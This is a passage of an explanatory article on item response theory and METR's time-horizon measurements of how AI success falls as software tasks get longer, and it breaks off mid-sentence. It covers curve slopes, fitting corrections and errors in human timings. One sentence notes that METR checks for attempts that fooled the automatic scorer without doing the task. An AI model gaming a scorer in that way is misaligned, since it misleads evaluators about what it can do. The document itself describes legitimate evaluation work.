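# Measuring how sharply AI performance falls as tasks get harder

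## Success curves, slopes and item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. An IRT model uses a record of who got which questions right to jointly estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question, or item. Psychologists developed these models for people, and testing organisations use them for exams such as the GRE. AI researchers have borrowed them because AI benchmarks yield the same kind of record. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) points out that both fields work from a table with a row for each student or AI system and a column for each item.

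Most users of item response theory (IRT) want to compare test-takers' ability, but the same models can also help describe how quickly a test-taker's success falls as items get harder. An AI system's success curve plots its chance of success against difficulty. Some curves drop from near-certain success to near-certain failure within a narrow range of difficulty, while others decline over a wide one.

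Suppose two systems, Sharp and Gradual, attempt the same number of tasks at each of five evenly spaced levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Sharp | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (easiest) | 99.8% | 73% |
| −1 | 95% | 62% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 5% | 38% |
| 2 (hardest) | 0.2% | 27% |

Both systems average 50%, so a leaderboard would list them as tied. But Sharp almost never fails on the easiest tasks, while Gradual fails on more than a quarter of them and solves more than a quarter of the hardest.

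Psychologists noticed long ago that people with the same average score can differ in how sharply their success falls as questions get harder. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, drew curves for three imaginary test-takers who all answered half the questions correctly, one steep and two shallower. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, made the same point with two imaginary agents that both score 0.625 on average. One is consistently good on easy items and then falls off sharply, while the other is about equally unreliable at every difficulty. To tell such agents apart, an analyst needs a difficulty scale for the items and a number for how fast success declines along it.

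### Log-odds and the logistic curve

A system at 95% has little room to improve and one at 50% has a lot, so a straight line through percentages soon runs past 100% or below zero. Statisticians therefore work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 50% chance of success has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance about 1, an 88% chance about 2 and a 95% chance about 3. Chances below 50% have the corresponding negative values, so 27% is about −1.

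The formula that turns log-odds x back into a probability is the logistic function:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. In the table above, Sharp's log-odds of success fall by 3 with each step up in difficulty, and Gradual's fall by 0.5. These numbers are the slopes of their success curves, so Sharp's curve is six times as steep.

### The Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models

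The simplest IRT model carries the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, on the same scale:

log-odds of success = θ − b

When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is 50%. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

A high a makes the item sensitive to small differences in ability around its difficulty. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor c, because even a hopeless test-taker gets some multiple-choice questions right:

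P = c + (1 − c) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Take a test-taker with ability 1 and two items, one with difficulty 0 and one with difficulty 2.

| Model | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 73% | 27% |
| Two-parameter, a = 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Three-parameter, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 91% | 34% |

*Applying modern psychometric techniques to melodic discrimination testing* also describes a four-parameter version, which adds a ceiling for inattention, so that a strong test-taker can still slip on an easy item. If an analyst leaves out the floor and ceiling, lucky guesses on hard items and careless slips on easy ones make the curve look flatter than it is. Some psychometricians, including Trabin and Weiss, multiply the discrimination by 1.7, so a discrimination of 1 in their notation means 1.7 units of log-odds.

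Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, proves that under the Rasch model the total score contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. Test-takers who get the same number of items right therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items those were. Sharp and Gradual have the same total on the same items, so the model gives both an ability of 0. With the difficulties in the table, it then predicts success rates of 88%, 73%, 50%, 27% and 12% for both, a curve that is too shallow for Sharp and too steep for Gradual.

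### Discrimination and slope

The two-parameter model may look like the remedy, since it has a parameter for steepness. But that parameter belongs to the item.

Discrimination measures how quickly the chance of success on a single item rises with the test-taker's ability. On an item with high discrimination, that chance climbs from near zero to near certainty over a small range of ability. The slope of a success curve measures how quickly a single test-taker's chance of success falls as items get harder. If the slope is steep, that chance drops sharply over a small range of difficulty.

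Standard models estimate discrimination separately for each item and assume that all test-takers share the same slope. The two are easy to confuse because the formula multiplies discrimination, a, by the whole gap between ability and difficulty. If every item has a discrimination of 2, then every test-taker loses 2 units of log-odds per unit of difficulty, and the formula has no term that would let Sharp differ from Gradual. If discrimination varies between items, the success curves become bumpy, but any two test-takers with equal ability get the same bumps. Trabin and Weiss give an example of a test-taker with ability 1 and nine items. The model uses only the ability and the item parameters to predict near-certain success on the three easy items, 80%, 82% and 85% on three of medium difficulty, and 8%, 10% and 22% on three hard ones.

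The obvious extension is to give each test-taker a slope s of its own:

log-odds of success = s × (θ − b)

This model fits Sharp and Gradual exactly, with s = 3 and s = 0.5. But success curves with different slopes cross. Sharp is more likely than Gradual to succeed on every task easier than level 0 and less likely on every harder task, so which system is more able depends on the difficulty of the task. Under the Rasch model, the ranking is the same at every difficulty, because one test-taker's odds of success divided by another's are the same on every item. Stanford AIMS Lab treats this constant ratio as a large part of the model's appeal.

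According to Trabin and Weiss, Benjamin Wright, a prominent advocate of the Rasch model, held that test developers must prevent slopes from varying between people, and that to postulate and study such variation would "wreak havoc with the logic and practice of measurement". That rule is reasonable for someone building an exam, who can throw out awkward items, but poor for someone studying how AI systems fail, because it rules out in advance the differences in slope they want to investigate.

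### Why the unit of difficulty matters

In the model with personal slopes, we can multiply every ability and difficulty by 10 and divide every slope by 10 without changing the product s × (θ − b) or, therefore, any predicted probability. The five levels then run from −20 to 20, and Sharp and Gradual have slopes of 0.3 and 0.05, but no set of answers could show which version is right.

So a slope of 3 has no absolute meaning on a latent scale, a scale that the statistical model infers from the pattern of answers. But the ratio between slopes is the same in both versions, with Sharp six times as steep as Gradual. A statistical model with a slope for each test-taker can therefore rank test-takers by steepness, as long as they all appear in one analysis on one scale.

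This stretching also occurs in the Rasch model, which has no parameter for steepness. The model fixes the slope at 1, so differences in steepness change the spread of the estimated abilities and difficulties instead. Carroll (1990), in *Estimating Item and Ability Parameters in Homogeneous Tests*, simulated test answers using curves with a known common steepness and then fitted the Rasch model to them. The steeper the curves, the further apart the estimated abilities and difficulties were. Carroll called this a "hidden" discrimination parameter.

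Analysts usually set the unit of the ability scale by convention, most often by fixing the standard deviation of ability at 1. A slope is then the change in the log-odds of success per standard deviation of ability among the test-takers. Adding a few weak old AI models to the analysis widens the spread of ability, so every reported slope rises even though no system has changed. If two benchmarks are calibrated separately, slopes of 1.2 on coding and 0.8 on mathematics don't show which drop is steeper, because they have no common unit.

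An outside measure of difficulty, such as the number of digits in an addition problem or the time a skilled person needs for the task, fixes this. The slope then has a unit that anyone can check, such as log-odds per doubling of human time, and it does not depend on who else took the test. The measure can still be wrong. *Item Response Theory for NLP*, a conference tutorial (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of 111111111 + 333333333. This problem would count as hard if difficulty were measured by digits alone, but it is easy because the digits repeat and there is nothing to carry.

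Ranking systems by steepness can be unreliable when the difficulty levels are unevenly spaced. Suppose a weak system fails between levels 1 and 2, and a strong one between levels 7 and 9. The weak system looks steeper, but if the top levels are actually closer together in difficulty than the bottom ones, the order could reverse. Latent models avoid this problem by assuming that every curve is logistic, which then determines the spacing of the levels. Stanford AIMS Lab makes a similar point about the two-parameter model, whose unit comes from the assumed formula rather than the data. Comparisons are safest between systems that cross 50% at about the same difficulty, because any re-spacing there stretches both curves by the same factor.

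Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the logistic assumption altogether, because the curves they saw in practice were seldom smooth. They start from an outside measure of difficulty that begins at zero and define a system's capability Ψ as the area under its success curve. Then they weight each success by its difficulty, add these up to get a quantity M, and define the spread as

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

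The spread is zero for a system that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. For any curve that falls steadily from 100% to 0%, the spread equals the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the system breaks down. If the levels cover the whole curve, the spread of a logistic curve is about 1.8 divided by the slope, which is 0.6 levels for Sharp and 3.6 for Gradual. Spread is measured in units of difficulty, so it needs a good outside measure of difficulty as much as slope does.

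### What psychologists found in people

The idea of measuring one person's steepness goes back to Charles Mosier in the early 1940s. Psychophysicists were already plotting how often a person notices a stimulus against its strength. Mosier did the same for mental tests, with item difficulty in place of stimulus strength. He estimated the person's ability from the curve's position and their variability from its width. When he compared estimates from the odd-numbered and even-numbered items, the reliability was 0.88 for ability but 0.55 for variability. Trabin and Weiss suspect that the modest figure for variability is why nobody pursued the idea for the next thirty years. The result is also an early sign that a curve's steepness is generally harder to measure than its position.

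David Weiss rediscovered the curve in 1973 while designing computerised tests that adapt to the test-taker, and James Lumsden proposed it independently in 1977. Lumsden's theory was that a person's ability fluctuates from moment to moment, and that the person passes an item whenever their ability at that moment exceeds the item's difficulty. In this theory, the smaller the fluctuations, the steeper the person's curve. Lumsden called a person's steadiness "person reliability", which Ferrando and Navarro-González (2021), in *Reliability and External Validity of Personality Test Scores*, write as 1 divided by the variance of the fluctuations.

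In its pure form, the theory put all the error in people and none in items. Ferrando and Navarro-González say it failed because it wrongly implied that all items discriminate equally well and that longer tests are no more reliable than short ones. By 1980 Lumsden had retreated to the view that items also have error, but all in the same amount. Lumsden's *Variations on a theme by Thurstone* (1980) showed that Rasch models and two-parameter models both follow from one older model of judgement, with different restrictions on its parameters. Few researchers studied the error in people. *Person Fit and Person Reliability*, a note on a website about Rasch measurement, remarks that attempts to define an index of it had been rare.

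Ferrando and Navarro-González use a model, built for personality questionnaires, in which both the test-taker and the items contribute error. The same reasoning applies to right-or-wrong items. If the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty both fluctuate, the variances add. A test-taker whose ability fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a fairly steep curve on items with no noise. If the items have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation becomes √(0.25 + 1), about 1.1, and the curve is less than half as steep, even though the test-taker is as steady as before. Errors in an outside measure of difficulty flatten the curve in the same way, so a gradual curve may only reflect poor measurement of difficulty.

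Trabin and Weiss ran the most direct test of whether people differ in steepness. They gave 216 five-option vocabulary questions to 151 psychology undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, sorted the questions into nine groups by difficulty, and plotted each student's share of correct answers in each group. Then they compared that curve with the one the three-parameter model predicts from the student's ability alone. The prediction fitted over 90% of the students. Fifteen departed from it significantly, where chance would produce about eight, and only four of the fifteen did so on both halves of the test. One of those four got only 75% of the easiest questions right and then 50% in the seventh group. Carelessness followed by lucky guessing could explain this, as Trabin and Weiss say, and so could an unusual education, such as an international student's.

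They also built two curves for each student from matched halves of the test and measured the distance between them. It averaged 0.28, against 0.70 to 0.78 for the curves of two students paired at random. For two students of equal ability the distance was 0.25 to 0.29, so a student's two curves were no more alike than the curves of two different students with the same ability. Each point is based on only twelve questions, and chance alone produces a distance of about this size. The comparison could therefore miss modest differences in steepness, but it would detect differences like the one between Sharp and Gradual, at least if they were common.

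This is fairly good evidence for giving everyone the same slope, as standard models do, when people like these take a test like this one. Vocabulary suits that assumption because most people learn common words before rare ones. But when Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze puzzles to 496 participants, about 13% of them failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. A person's capability also seems partly separate from how sharply their performance falls. The correlation between capability and a normalised version of the researchers' measure of sharpness was 0.03 on the mazes and 0.36 among 48 people who completed letter series.

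Carroll compared kinds of ability rather than people, which is closer to what one wants to know about AI. The hypothesis was that some abilities have a characteristically steep curve for everybody and others a shallow one. The curve might be steep for telling two musical pitches apart, which depends on how finely the ear resolves a physical difference. It might be shallow for knowledge of vocabulary or history, because anyone can happen to know a rare word or miss a common one. Carroll analysed three subtests of a standard battery, on picture vocabulary, concept formation and visual closure, using answers from 1,800 people in eight samples of 225. The subtests differed in steepness, and an established IRT program ranked them in the same order as Carroll's own method.

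The result is suggestive, but the unit problem makes it hard to interpret. Carroll set the standard deviation of ability to 1 for each test, so each steepness is relative to how much people vary in that ability. A subtest on which people differ enormously would have a steep curve even if everyone's success declined gently on some outside measure of difficulty.

### Assumptions that matter for AI systems

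IRT models of this kind assume that one ability explains all the answers. Lalor and colleagues warn that a single ability is seldom enough to explain how a system behaves on broad or complicated tasks. When the assumption is wrong, the success curve can look gradual even if the system fails suddenly in each subject. For example, a system might solve every mathematics problem up to a high level of difficulty, but no programming problem above a very low one. If a test contains equal numbers of problems from both subjects at each level, the system's curve stays flat at 50% between the two breaking points. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found milder cases among programs for completing letter series. Two programs built on arithmetic progressions solved some difficult arithmetic series but missed simpler series that followed other patterns, so their curves were less compact than those of most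 human participants.

The models also assume local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Questions about the same reading passage violate this assumption, and so do benchmark items that share a prompt template, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes. A hundred items from ten templates therefore provide less information than a hundred unrelated items, and an analyst who ignores this will be too confident about the slope.

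An evaluator can estimate an AI model's chance of success on a single item by asking it the same question many times, provided the model keeps no memory between queries and its answers involve some randomness. This doesn't work well with people, because they remember the question. Repeated testing can distinguish a system that always solves the same half of the tasks at some difficulty level from one that has an even chance on each task, even though both appear as 50% on a success curve.

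Finally, IRT needs enough test-takers, because it estimates an item's difficulty from who fails it. Exam boards have thousands of candidates, but AI evaluators may have only a handful of models. Lalor and colleagues ask whether the ten models in one set of results are too few to use IRT at all. They also object that an AI system's estimated ability depends on which other systems are in the analysis.

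Carroll's simulations estimated a single steepness shared by all test-takers. With 100 simulated people and 45 items, the typical error was about 0.09, for true values that mostly lay around 1 in real tests. With 400 people, it fell to about 0.07. When test-takers could get half the answers right by guessing, the errors roughly tripled, to 0.27 and 0.20. With an outside measure of difficulty, an analyst can fit a curve to one system alone, without data from many others. This requires many tasks, spread widely enough in difficulty that the system passes nearly all of the easiest and fails nearly all of the hardest.

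## Software tasks timed by human experts

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known test that plots AI success against an outside measure of difficulty, the time a task takes a competent person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed summarising each AI system by its 50% time horizon, which is how long competent people take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. METR reported in a 2025 announcement with the same title that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a system will succeed. It suggested that this is because AI agents often have more trouble stringing together many actions than carrying out any single one.

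METR's chart of rising time horizons is often cited in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. Each point on the chart comes from a fitted curve, whose slope can show how sharply a system's success falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR fits a success curve

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The suite contains 66 very short software tasks, 157 longer ones in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five machine-learning research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. Skilled people need about a second for the shortest task and more than 20 hours for the longest. The tasks are grouped into 79 families of similar tasks, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier margins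 of error.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. The contractors come to each task with little background, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

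Each AI system then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, with tools that let it run code and read the results. METR's staff look for attempts that fooled the scorer without doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results separately:

log-odds of success = s × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and s is the slope, the amount by which each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms and a slope β, and s is 0.69 times β.) The fitted h and s are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The fit gives less weight to each task from a large family, so that twenty similar tasks don't dominate the curve.

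A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeds on a two-hour task therefore depends largely on the particular task. If the time humans take were a perfect measure of difficulty, tasks of the same length would have similar success rates, and the curve would probably be steeper.

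### From the slope to the 80% and 99% horizons

At the 80% time horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.39. The formula then says that s × log₂(h / t) = 1.39, which gives

80% horizon = 50% horizon / 2^(1.39 / s)

With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, 1.39 / 0.6 is 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5. The 80% horizon is then a fifth of the 50% horizon. The same formula works for 99% reliability with 4.6 in place of 1.39. Suppose three systems all have a 50% time horizon of 10 hours:

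| Slope per doubling | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 minutes | 1 second |
| 0.6 | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1.2 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 42 minutes |

GPT-5 resembles the middle row. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A slope of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes, close to the published figure. The two published figures imply a slope of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5's chance of success falls from 80% on 25-minute tasks to 20% on tasks of about 12.5 hours, a 30-fold increase in the time a human expert needs.

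METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although a user who needs reliable work might care about it more than the 50% and 80% horizons. Extrapolating from GPT-5's slope puts it at about 30 seconds. METR says that measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method.

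Suppose a system fails 0.5% of the time on any task, however easy, perhaps because of a software fault. With a slope of 0.6, this lowers the 80% horizon by about 3% but cuts the 99% horizon by more than half. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends for those two have been so alike.

### How failures on easy tasks flatten the curve

By early 2026 the best systems were solving most of METR's tasks, and their horizons began to depend on details of the analysis. In March, Barry, writing for METR, tested how much those details mattered. Many of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, about 12 hours.

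METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which included a penalty that grew with the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop estimates from becoming extreme, but this one pulled every slope towards zero and made all the curves slightly too shallow. A flattened curve still has to match the system's overall success rate, so it pivots around the middle of the task range. This shifts a strong system's 50% point, which is already at the long end, towards even longer tasks, and a weak system's towards even shorter ones. When METR removed the penalty, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while 80% horizons generally rose. GPT-5's published figures date from before the correction, so its slope of 0.56 is probably a little too low.

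The logistic curve has another weakness, which METR's correction didn't address. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. The standard fitting method penalises these failures heavily. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds the same penalty as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A shallower slope reduces this penalty by lowering the predicted success rate on short tasks, but it also changes the predictions for tasks of all other lengths.

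To measure the effect, Barry edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the system's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The curve's slope rose from about 0.4 per doubling to about 0.65, so a few failures on tasks that take a person minutes had made the curve more than a third shallower.

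Opus 4.6 is an extreme case because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. A system with a 12-hour horizon therefore has plenty of results on tasks that are easy for it but hardly any on tasks it almost always fails, so the hard end of its curve is poorly constrained.

Barry also tried eleven alternatives to METR's curve. Some kept the logistic shape but capped success at 99.5%, or accounted for how repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Others used shapes that leave more room for surprising failures, or the Weibull curve from the study of survival times. Four smoothed the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lowered the 50% horizon and many raised the 80% horizon, which makes the drop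 between those two points steeper.

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters even more. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the RE-Bench problems. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the gap just reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

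### Errors in the human times

Human times also contain errors. When Barry compared different people's times on the same task, about 80% of individual times appeared to be within a factor of 3 of the task's true length. For tasks that METR had both estimated and timed, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4, so estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of about 1.5 doublings.

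Errors of this size limit how steep any measured curve can be. Suppose a system solves every task up to some true length and nothing longer. If all the human times were estimates like these, some tasks it failed would look short and some it solved would look long. The spread of a logistic curve is about 1.8 divided by its slope, so errors with a spread of 1.5 doublings would make this abrupt drop appear as a slope of roughly 1.2. The slopes in METR's data are only about half as steep, and a slope of 0.6 has a spread of 3 doublings. Since variances add, errors in estimated times would account for only about a quarter of the variance behind the gradual decline.

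Noise also makes the longest tasks look longer than they are, because tasks with overestimated times are more likely to rank among the longest. That inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest systems. Barry tried to correct for this with a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds extra noise to the human times, refits the curves on 200 noisy copies of the data at each noise level, and records how the horizons change. It then extends the trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise.

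The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 on the full suite. The slopes come from applying the formula above to Barry's horizons.

| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic with its own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| The same, with success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h | 7 h 4 min | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 0.58 | 0.58 |

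Before the correction, the three methods' estimates differ by almost 4 hours. Afterwards they are within an hour of each other, and the slopes are within 0.06. This is some reason to think Opus 4.6's unusually shallow curve came largely from noisy data.

It isn't a strong reason, because SIMEX has to extend a trend beyond the data. When Barry added about as much noise as the task times already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. Barry could not rule out any correction between 0% and 60%. A cruder check that capped task times at 8 hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10–15%.

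ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, used a different method to carry the uncertainty in human times through METR's calculation. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's method ignores people who attempted a task and failed. Counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them.

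ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. This would compress the long end of the scale and make every curve look steeper than it should.

### One slope for all systems

Barry's most important result on steepness comes from testing predictions. For each system and task family, Barry fitted a curve without that system's attempts at that family, then used the curve to predict the results of those attempts. Leaving out whole families is a fairer test than leaving out single tasks, because tasks within a family can be so similar that the result on one predicts the result on another.

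The version with a single slope for all systems made the best predictions on both measures of error. Barry had first pulled each system's slope part of the way towards a common value. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, so Barry gave every system the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, repeated the comparison with 26 systems, and the shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. Barry's horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a shared slope of about 0.58 per doubling, which makes every system's 80% horizon about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

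This doesn't prove that all systems decline equally sharply. A separate slope for each system improves predictions only if the real differences between slopes are large compared with the errors in estimating them, and in METR's data they apparently are not. Trabin and Weiss had a similar result with their vocabulary test.

The evidence here doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5 declines more steeply as tasks get harder. METR's separate fits give slopes of about 0.41 for Opus 4.6 and 0.56 for GPT-5, but Barry's edit to the results on tasks under 15 minutes moved the Opus 4.6 slope by more than that difference, and the noise correction moved it by nearly as much. A report that a new model has improved more at 80% than at 50% is also a claim about slope, so it has the same weakness.

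If every AI system has the same slope, METR's method becomes the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every system, so it adds no information about a particular system beyond the 50% horizon.

The prediction test was much less decisive about the shape of the curve. Most of the logistic versions, the Weibull curve and one of the smoothing methods predicted about equally well. But Nguyen and Fithian improved on the shared-slope logistic by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time human experts took, again in the same way for every system.

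### Newer models and the human slope

The online essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* nevertheless argues that newer models have shallower curves and are catching up with the people who did METR's tasks.

People fail long tasks too. A logistic curve fitted to attempts by METR's human contractors gives a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and, if extended, about 3% on month-long tasks. The author therefore sees little sense in requiring an AI system to reach 50% success at every task length before calling it human-level, and prefers to measure the longest task on which the system is more reliable than the contractors. For GPT-5 this was 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4 per doubling of task length for the contractors, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's success rate fell faster as tasks got longer.

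That crossing point had been doubling every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It can also become infinite. If a system already beats people on short tasks and its slope becomes as shallow as theirs, the curves never cross, and the system does better than people at every length. The author wrote in a later addendum that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively caught up with the human slope.

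The comparison with people is useful because it shows that a falling success curve isn't unique to AI. The claim about a trend is much weaker because, as the author acknowledges, the slopes are noisy. Even among OpenAI's models, with the oldest excluded, a straight line explains only about 30% of the variation. If that line continued, AI systems would match the human slope in about 2029, while extending the trend in crossing points gives 2026 or 2027. The author prefers the second method, but both are supposed to predict when AI catches up with people.

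Barry's results suggest that the trend could be an artefact. The essay uses slopes from before METR removed the penalty that flattened its curves. Stronger systems also run out of tasks that they nearly always fail, which gives more influence to occasional failures on short tasks and errors in the longest human times. Both tend to make the fitted curve shallower, so newer models would appear to have shallower curves even if every system had the same slope. The result for Opus 4.6 is consistent with this explanation, since its slope returned to between 0.54 and 0.60 after the noise correction.

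Such errors in slope have a large effect on the crossing point. If GPT-5 had a slope of 0.45 instead of 0.56, with the same 50% horizon, its curve would cross the human curve at about 17 hours instead of 4.5. This change in slope is smaller than the one Barry produced by editing the short-task results.

METR gives little weight to its contractors' success rates because it gave the contractors poor incentives to finish long tasks. Some of the drop in the human curve may therefore come from people giving up. Raising the human success rate on 16-hour tasks to 50% makes the human curve shallower still and moves the projected date at which AI systems overtake people at every length from September 2026 to December 2026. Raising it to 80% moves the date to April 2027. These projections all extend the human curve far beyond the tasks anyone attempted.

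### The November 2026 update

Measurement became harder during 2026 as models saturated the task suite. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new METR results that use a longer suite, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The results include time horizons, diagnostics for the time-horizon method and a capability index called the MCI.

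The new suite adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

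Models did worse at work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result shows how sharply success falls as that kind of task gets harder.

The longer tasks should help to measure steepness. A system with a horizon of a work week would solve more than half of even the longest tasks in the old suite, leaving almost no data on the lower half of its curve. Tasks well beyond the horizon can provide that data. But Cotra had already pointed out in March that METR has to guess human times more often for long tasks, and errors in those guesses flatten the curve. A shallower slope on the new suite could therefore reflect less accurate human times.

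If the shared slope of about 0.6 also holds for the new tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons are 2.3 doublings apart. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best systems would close that gap in about 8 months. By the summer of 2027, their successors would complete 80% of the time the tasks that today's best systems complete half the time. Reaching 99% on the same tasks would take 7.7 doublings, or more than two years.

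## The same software data with a difficulty estimated for each task

Tasks that take humans the same time can differ in how hard they are for an AI system. On many tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 either succeeds on every attempt or fails on every attempt, yet METR's curve treats all two-hour tasks as equally hard. About two dozen systems have attempted the same tasks, so an item response model can estimate each task's difficulty from which systems failed it. The model can then use human time to predict difficulty instead of treating it as the measure of difficulty.

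Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, applied the two-parameter model to METR's data in this way. In Moss's version, a task's difficulty b depends partly on its human time t:

b = u + v × log₂ t + e

Difficulty rises by v with each doubling of human time, and each task's difficulty differs from that trend by its own amount, e. Moss used Bayesian statistics, starting from prior assumptions about plausible values and revising them using the data.

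Moss found that the departures were large, with one standard deviation of e affecting difficulty as much as multiplying the human time by 4.7, or 2.2 doublings. A ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is about as hard for an AI system as an ordinary 47-minute task. At two standard deviations the multiplier is about 23, so the ten-minute task is as hard as an ordinary task of nearly four hours.

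### Typical and average success

Because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. It can mean an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, which Moss calls typical success, or an average success rate of 80% across all one-hour tasks, easy and hard, which Moss calls marginal success. Someone who gives a system a one-hour task without knowing how hard it is for its length needs the marginal success rate.

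As tasks get longer, a system's average success rate falls more gradually than its success rate on tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Suppose the system's log-odds of success on typical tasks fall by 1 with each step up in length, and task difficulties at each length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. The table starts at the length where the system has a 50% chance of success and moves towards shorter tasks.

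| Steps shorter | Success on a typical task | Average success | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 88% | 78% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 2.6 |

The log-odds of the average change by 2.6 over four steps, or about 0.65 per step, although the slope for typical tasks is 1. Hard tasks cause the difference. Where a typical task has an 88% chance, a task 2 units easier has 98%, a gain of 10 points, but a task 2 units harder has only 50%, a loss of 38. A good approximation for any slope s and any spread v in log-odds units is

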